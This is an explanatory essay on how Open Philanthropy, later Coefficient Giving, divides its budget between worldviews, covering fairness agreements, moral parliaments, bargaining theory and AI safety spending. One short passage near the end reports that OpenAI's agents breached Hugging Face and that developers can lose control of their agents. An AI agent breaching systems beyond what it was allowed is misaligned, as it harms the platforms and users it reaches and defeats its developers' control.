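The near-termist gains nothing from variance normalization here, and can lose. If the chance of a high-risk world were 60%, the method would still give the longtermist everything in that world and nothing in the other. The near-termist would then expect 40 units, compared with 50 without a deal, so it is hard to describe the result as a deal both sides would have agreed to. Cotra thought the two ideas were closely related, since both are meant to measure how good an opportunity is relative to a worldview's usual range.

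That range depends on which options the funder counts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grantmaker who is torn between valuing all sentient creatures and valuing only humans. The applications propose cash transfers, vegan leaflets, a disease program that mostly helps humans, and a migraine study that would inject rats with random chemicals. The values are:

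| | All species count | Only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease program | 15 | 9 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 |

Neither view favors the rat study, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the others. But with equal credence in both views, including it switches the result of variance normalization from the disease program to the cash transfers. The rat study widens the range of values on the all-species view so much that the differences between the other grants look small. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among options for which no alternative is better on one view without being worse on the other.

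Karnofsky's third idea is to make up for what other philanthropists neglect. Suppose two worldviews are equally appealing, but one already gets $990 million from other donors and the other gets $10 million. Another $10 million would double the neglected worldview's funding but increase the other's by only about 1%. People who didn't know which worldview would be popular might well agree in advance to favor the one that turned out to be neglected. Under this rule, a worldview can gain because of how other donors spend their money, even if its own opportunities are no better than expected.

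### Parliaments and bargaining theories

Philosophers have also imagined settling one person's moral uncertainty by negotiation. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, described a moral parliament, an idea he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on different issues and then vote, and the person follows the parliament's decision. Karnofsky doesn't appear to have used the term "moral parliament" in either of his posts.

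Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could decide everything. In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

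*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this further with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and prefer the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 think that eating pork is always wrong. Few delegates would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it.

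Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formula instead of a vote. If the credences in two theories are p and 1 − p, their method, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximizes

(gain for theory A)^p × (gain for theory B)^(1 − p).

Bargaining between moral theories, like a fairness agreement, needs no exchange rate. But the gains depend on a fallback, which is what would happen if the talks failed. Unlike the parties to a real negotiation, theories in someone's head have no actual fallback, so one has to be chosen, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling choice.

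In the example with the two worlds, the outcome depends heavily on the fallback. If the longtermist and the near-termist would otherwise toss a coin for the whole budget, each expects as much good as from an even split. With equal credences, the formula then gives the longtermist $81.25 in the high-risk world, the same as Gauthier's rule. If both would otherwise get nothing, the formula gives the longtermist the full $100 in that world, and the near-termist's expected good falls from 59.4 to 50. Fairness agreements usually avoid this problem by starting from an initial division of the money, but the funder has to justify that division separately.

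Fairness agreements differ most from these approaches in what the parties know. In a moral parliament and in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method, the parties bargain with the person's current beliefs. If our two parties met only after learning that the world is high-risk, each would want as much of the $100 as possible. With constant returns, equal credences and a fallback of nothing for either side, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula would split it evenly, whereas the deal made before they learned this would have given the longtermist $80.

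A parliament can still shift influence by trading between issues, but the result depends on which issues it considers together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more, and commonsense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she considers each choice separately, their method has her toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which is almost as good as the best combination under either theory. A funder that makes separate agreements about AI risk and factory farming could miss similar trades.

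Newberry and Ord see the same dilemma for the moral parliament. Considering every decision at once would solve the problem in theory, but nobody could do it. If a parliament considers choices one at a time, its decisions can even form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected value across theories. One of their reasons concerns James, who wants to divide his donations between fighting poverty and helping animals. If returns are constant, their bargaining formula rates an even split no higher than a coin toss that sends all the money to one cause. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. Open Philanthropy would also have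 practical reasons to object, since a coin toss could leave it with only one field to work in and learn from.

They think the best argument for bargaining is that it is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny probability determines the decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. That advantage matters more to a funder like Open Philanthropy, which divided its money partly to keep nearly all of it from going to one worldview.

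## Effects on the budget, including AI safety

In 2018 Open Philanthropy hadn't chosen a formula for fairness agreements, so it planned to rely on its staff's judgment. Its update from that January describes a process that begins with a list of possible buckets and notes on the best grants each could make at different funding levels. Interested staff members would each write down how they would divide the money and how quickly total giving should grow. They would then discuss what the answers implied. For example, someone might point out that a colleague's division moved very little money through fairness agreements, or that it gave up a lot of value according to one worldview.

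Staff might also fill in a spreadsheet like the one GiveWell uses for its cost-effectiveness estimates. Each person would enter their credence in each worldview and indicate which worldviews should benefit from fairness agreements. The funders of Good Ventures, who made the final decisions, would see a summary of the staff's judgments and reasoning.

The planned spreadsheet would show the median answers, but these may not add up to the whole budget. Suppose three people divide the money between the longtermist, human-centric and animal-inclusive worldviews as 60/30/10, 30/60/10 and 10/30/60. The medians are 30%, 30% and 10%, which leaves 30% unassigned. Staff who agreed that longtermists deserve extra money could also disagree about how to respond to new evidence if they started from different priors. The differences may have been modest in practice. Cotra guessed in the 80,000 Hours interview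 that her colleagues' preferred shares for longtermism might not differ by more than a factor of two.

### The expected allocations

Karnofsky thought the details could take many years to work out, but he published some likely results:

| Purpose | Expected allocation | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longtermist buckets | At least 50% of capital | Value at stake, fairness agreements, neglect by other donors |
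| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% of capital | Personal ethics, trust, protection against self-deception |
| Policy | At least $50 million a year | Expertise, staff, links with other donors |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year | Expertise, advisers, links with other donors |
| Farm animal welfare | Substantial, but growth undecided | The animal-inclusive worldview |

Fairness agreements helped to justify only the longtermist share. The reasons for the policy and science budgets were mainly practical.

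Straightforward charity means giving that clearly aims to help the less fortunate and doesn't depend on exotic claims. Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for it. He thought a version of himself who knew less about AI risk would distrust a funder who gave nothing of this kind, while other board members worried more about deceiving themselves. To him, less than 1% seemed clearly too little and more than 50% clearly too much. The 10% was a minimum, so Open Philanthropy would add money only if grants to such charities from the other buckets fell below it.

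The 10% had two halves. The first was 5% of each year's total giving, because a funder can't show its values this year through past donations. The second was 5% of all capital, which GiveWell could spend at whatever pace did the most good. Open Philanthropy offered GiveWell schedules for spending this second half that ranged from five years to more than 50, and GiveWell chose one near the fast end. Open Philanthropy added the two amounts, subtracted what it was already giving to GiveWell's operations and to newer charities, checked that the total hadn't changed too much from the year before, and rounded it to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017. Karnofsky (2018) used the same method in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* to reach $64 million the next year.

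Dividing the capital also meant giving up a single standard for all grants. A longtermist grant now had to do more good per dollar than the last dollar the longtermist bucket would otherwise spend, and grants from other buckets had their own standards. Open Philanthropy wanted stable budgets so that specialists could plan, and it expected to phase in large changes over several years. Even a deal that it fully enforced might therefore take years to affect its grants.

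### The argument from AI

Karnofsky thought longtermism would do well under many versions of a fairness agreement. Berger (2025) recalls in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that in 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If this was right, people now had an unusually good chance to affect the long-term future, perhaps one of the best in history. Other philanthropists were also doing little about global catastrophic risks. A longtermist who knew nothing about the present would not have expected either of these circumstances, and fairness agreements give more money to a worldview when its opportunities turn out to be better than expected.

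He also favored a large longtermist share because the future could contain an enormous number of people, so much was at stake, and because he had come to take longtermism more seriously. His intuitions still leaned against the population ethics behind it.

The three arguments depend on different facts. If Karnofsky learned that transformative AI was 200 years away, the fairness argument would be much weaker, because the present would no longer look so special. But the future could still be just as large, and he would have no new reason to doubt longtermist ethics. If he learned instead that the future would contain far fewer people than he had thought, less value would be at stake, but a longtermist would still rather have money now than at most other times if AI was coming soon.

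The fairness argument is also incomplete, because other worldviews may also have turned out to offer better opportunities than expected, for example if helping chickens proved easier. The 2018 update doesn't compare these surprises, so it supports longtermists' claim to more money but doesn't show how much more.

Karnofsky thought some work on catastrophic risks might be worth funding just for the sake of people alive today. If AI could kill many of them within 20 years, near-termists might want to fund AI safety from their own bucket, without any fairness agreement. A growing AI safety budget is therefore weak evidence that longtermists received a transfer.

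### From three worldviews to many buckets

Open Philanthropy planned to study these questions further in 2018 by completing an investigation of normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral views are right. The investigation would include modeling those views as agents who make fairness agreements. The following year's review, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, doesn't mention the investigation, and Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published it.

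The review instead made "worldview investigations" a priority for 2019. These would examine debatable beliefs behind the choice of causes, such as that transformative AI might well arrive by 2036. Cotra took on the timing of AI, which she considered about the most urgent factual question for the budget. Open Philanthropy was then deciding which worldviews would get most of its planned growth. Her research could show whether the present was unusual, but not how much money to move if it was.

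Cotra told 80,000 Hours that by 2021 the organization had become less theoretical and was moving from three big worldviews toward perhaps 10 or 20 buckets, each with an estimate of cost-effectiveness in its own units. For several kinds of global health work, the unit might be years of healthy life per dollar. Staff would also consider how strange each bucket seemed, how soon they could see results, and how easily they might be fooling themselves, then argue about each one and reach a decision.

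This approach separates grants that a single longtermist bucket would combine. Making vaccines faster to produce seems sensible to most people, and a funder can watch the progress and defer to experts. Paying for someone with no track record to get a machine learning degree and then try AI safety research is riskier, because there are few experts to defer to. The results of building bunkers for disaster survivors could be even harder to observe. Cotra said her colleagues were more comfortable with grants like these if they looked more cost-effective by longtermist standards.

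Fairness agreements fit this system less easily. The vaccine and AI grants both serve the long-term future, so a longtermist can compare them directly without a deal between them. The remaining differences, such as how soon results appear, affect how confident the funder is, but they aren't separate goals that imaginary people could bargain over.

### Spending since 2018

In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended well over $100 million in grants across six main areas, including AI, biosecurity and farm animals, plus about $70 million to GiveWell's top charities and to newer charities that might join them. Karnofsky didn't give a separate total for AI, but the largest AI grant that year went toward launching the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy also chose to hold more money in reserve until it was more confident about its priorities. It had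 expected to recommend large sums for longtermist work, but that work was generally less ready for funding.

Annual spending is a poor test of the 50% forecast because that figure was a share of capital, and a worldview could be entitled to half the capital while spending little of it for years. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis that found about $336 million in AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion total. The AI safety figure excludes biosecurity and other longtermist work, so the longtermist share of spending was higher.

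Later figures show rapid growth, although the published sources don't cover every year:

| Year | Technical AI safety research | GiveWell's recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | — | About $70 million |
| 2024 | $46 million | $87 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | — |
| 2026 | — | $1 billion (committed) |

The figures in the AI column come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and exclude AI policy and programs that train new researchers. Total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, so technical AI safety's share of it roughly doubled. The amounts for AI as a whole are hard to establish. Berger, the chief executive, warned that the public grants database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not give a total for unpublished AI safety grants.

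For a time, AI and other longtermist work seemed to be taking money from global health. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found this apparent shift in rough 2025 estimates for funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget didn't follow that pattern. In December 2025 it had committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and it later raised this to $1 billion. The $4.5 billion promised for 2026 through 2028 is more than 10% of the capital unless the capital is $45 billion or more. Giving more than 10% is consistent with the 2018 plan, which set 10% as a minimum.

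### The current rationale

Coefficient Giving's current page on worldview diversification lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. According to the page, the organization generally divides resources by how credible or well supported each worldview seems overall, but has no precise formula for balancing them. The page doesn't mention a veil of ignorance, deals or fairness agreements.

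The public rationale has therefore changed since 2018, when credence and deals were separate considerations. The page doesn't show how staff make decisions in practice. They may still ask whether a worldview's opportunities are surprisingly good, or count such opportunities when judging how well supported the worldview is.

The CEO's letter also says that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalize the good done by an extra dollar within cause areas and sometimes across them, which doesn't fit well with the page. To do this across causes, staff need a common measure for the causes they compare. That is closer to the default approach than to a negotiation between worldviews with no shared unit. But the letter also says that the organization still faces some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews, so it still has the problem that fairness agreements were meant to solve.

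Fairness agreements have become harder to enforce because more of the money comes with conditions. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025. Many of them care about particular causes. Several, for example, put $104 million into a fund to reduce lead poisoning, and Berger wrote that treating such money as interchangeable would do donors a disservice. Open Philanthropy could still move Good Ventures' money to honor an agreement, but not money given for another purpose.

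### Has AI risk triggered a transfer?

Under the clause Cotra suggested in 2021, longtermists would gain money if AI risk proved larger or easier to reduce than it then seemed. To Open Philanthropy, the risk now seems easier to reduce. According to CEO Alexander Berger's letter, better AI models had made it easier to test safety ideas by early 2025, and the main obstacles were a lack of money and talent. Berger had already conceded that the organization was too slow to notice this and should have expanded its technical grants sooner.

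It is less clear whether the risk is larger. Berger was once skeptical that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. In the 2026 letter, he wrote that people who expected rapid progress had made much better predictions than he had, and that he now saw continued fast progress as the default. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but the letter includes no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

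Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The breach shows that developers can lose control of their agents in practice. It is much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, and someone who already expected such incidents in 2021 would have little reason to raise their estimate.

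No public document appears to show Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving applying Cotra's clause. To apply it, they would have needed to record how large and how tractable the risk seemed in 2021, and how much money would move if that changed. They attributed the tripling of technical AI safety grants to better research opportunities and a need to catch up. Both are reasons to spend more within a longtermist bucket, whether or not another worldview gives anything up.

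The budgets also don't show whether money moved between worldviews. Nearly every fund had more money in 2026, so an outsider can't tell whether global health would have received even more without a deal. Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff time was scarce and he wanted to build organizations that could use more money later. A longtermist bucket could therefore gain capital without spending it immediately.

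Reid gave different reasons for the increase in global health funding. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to spend faster, and the organization expected other donors to bring much more money to the field in the coming years. It therefore made sense to save lives while this was still relatively cheap and to help charities prepare for growth.

Much of the new money may come from AI. Stan reported that Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. If a large part of it went to AI safety, the work would be less neglected, and one of Karnofsky's reasons for giving longtermists extra money would weaken. For now, Coefficient Giving still describes critical problems "that no one owns" in *Project Tailwind*, its call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

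Coefficient Giving recently decided to donate any shares it receives from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a global health charity. The donation is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). But the shares will probably be worth most if AI companies do very well. If rapid progress also makes AI more dangerous, malaria nets will get more money in some of the same scenarios in which Cotra's clause would give more to longtermists.
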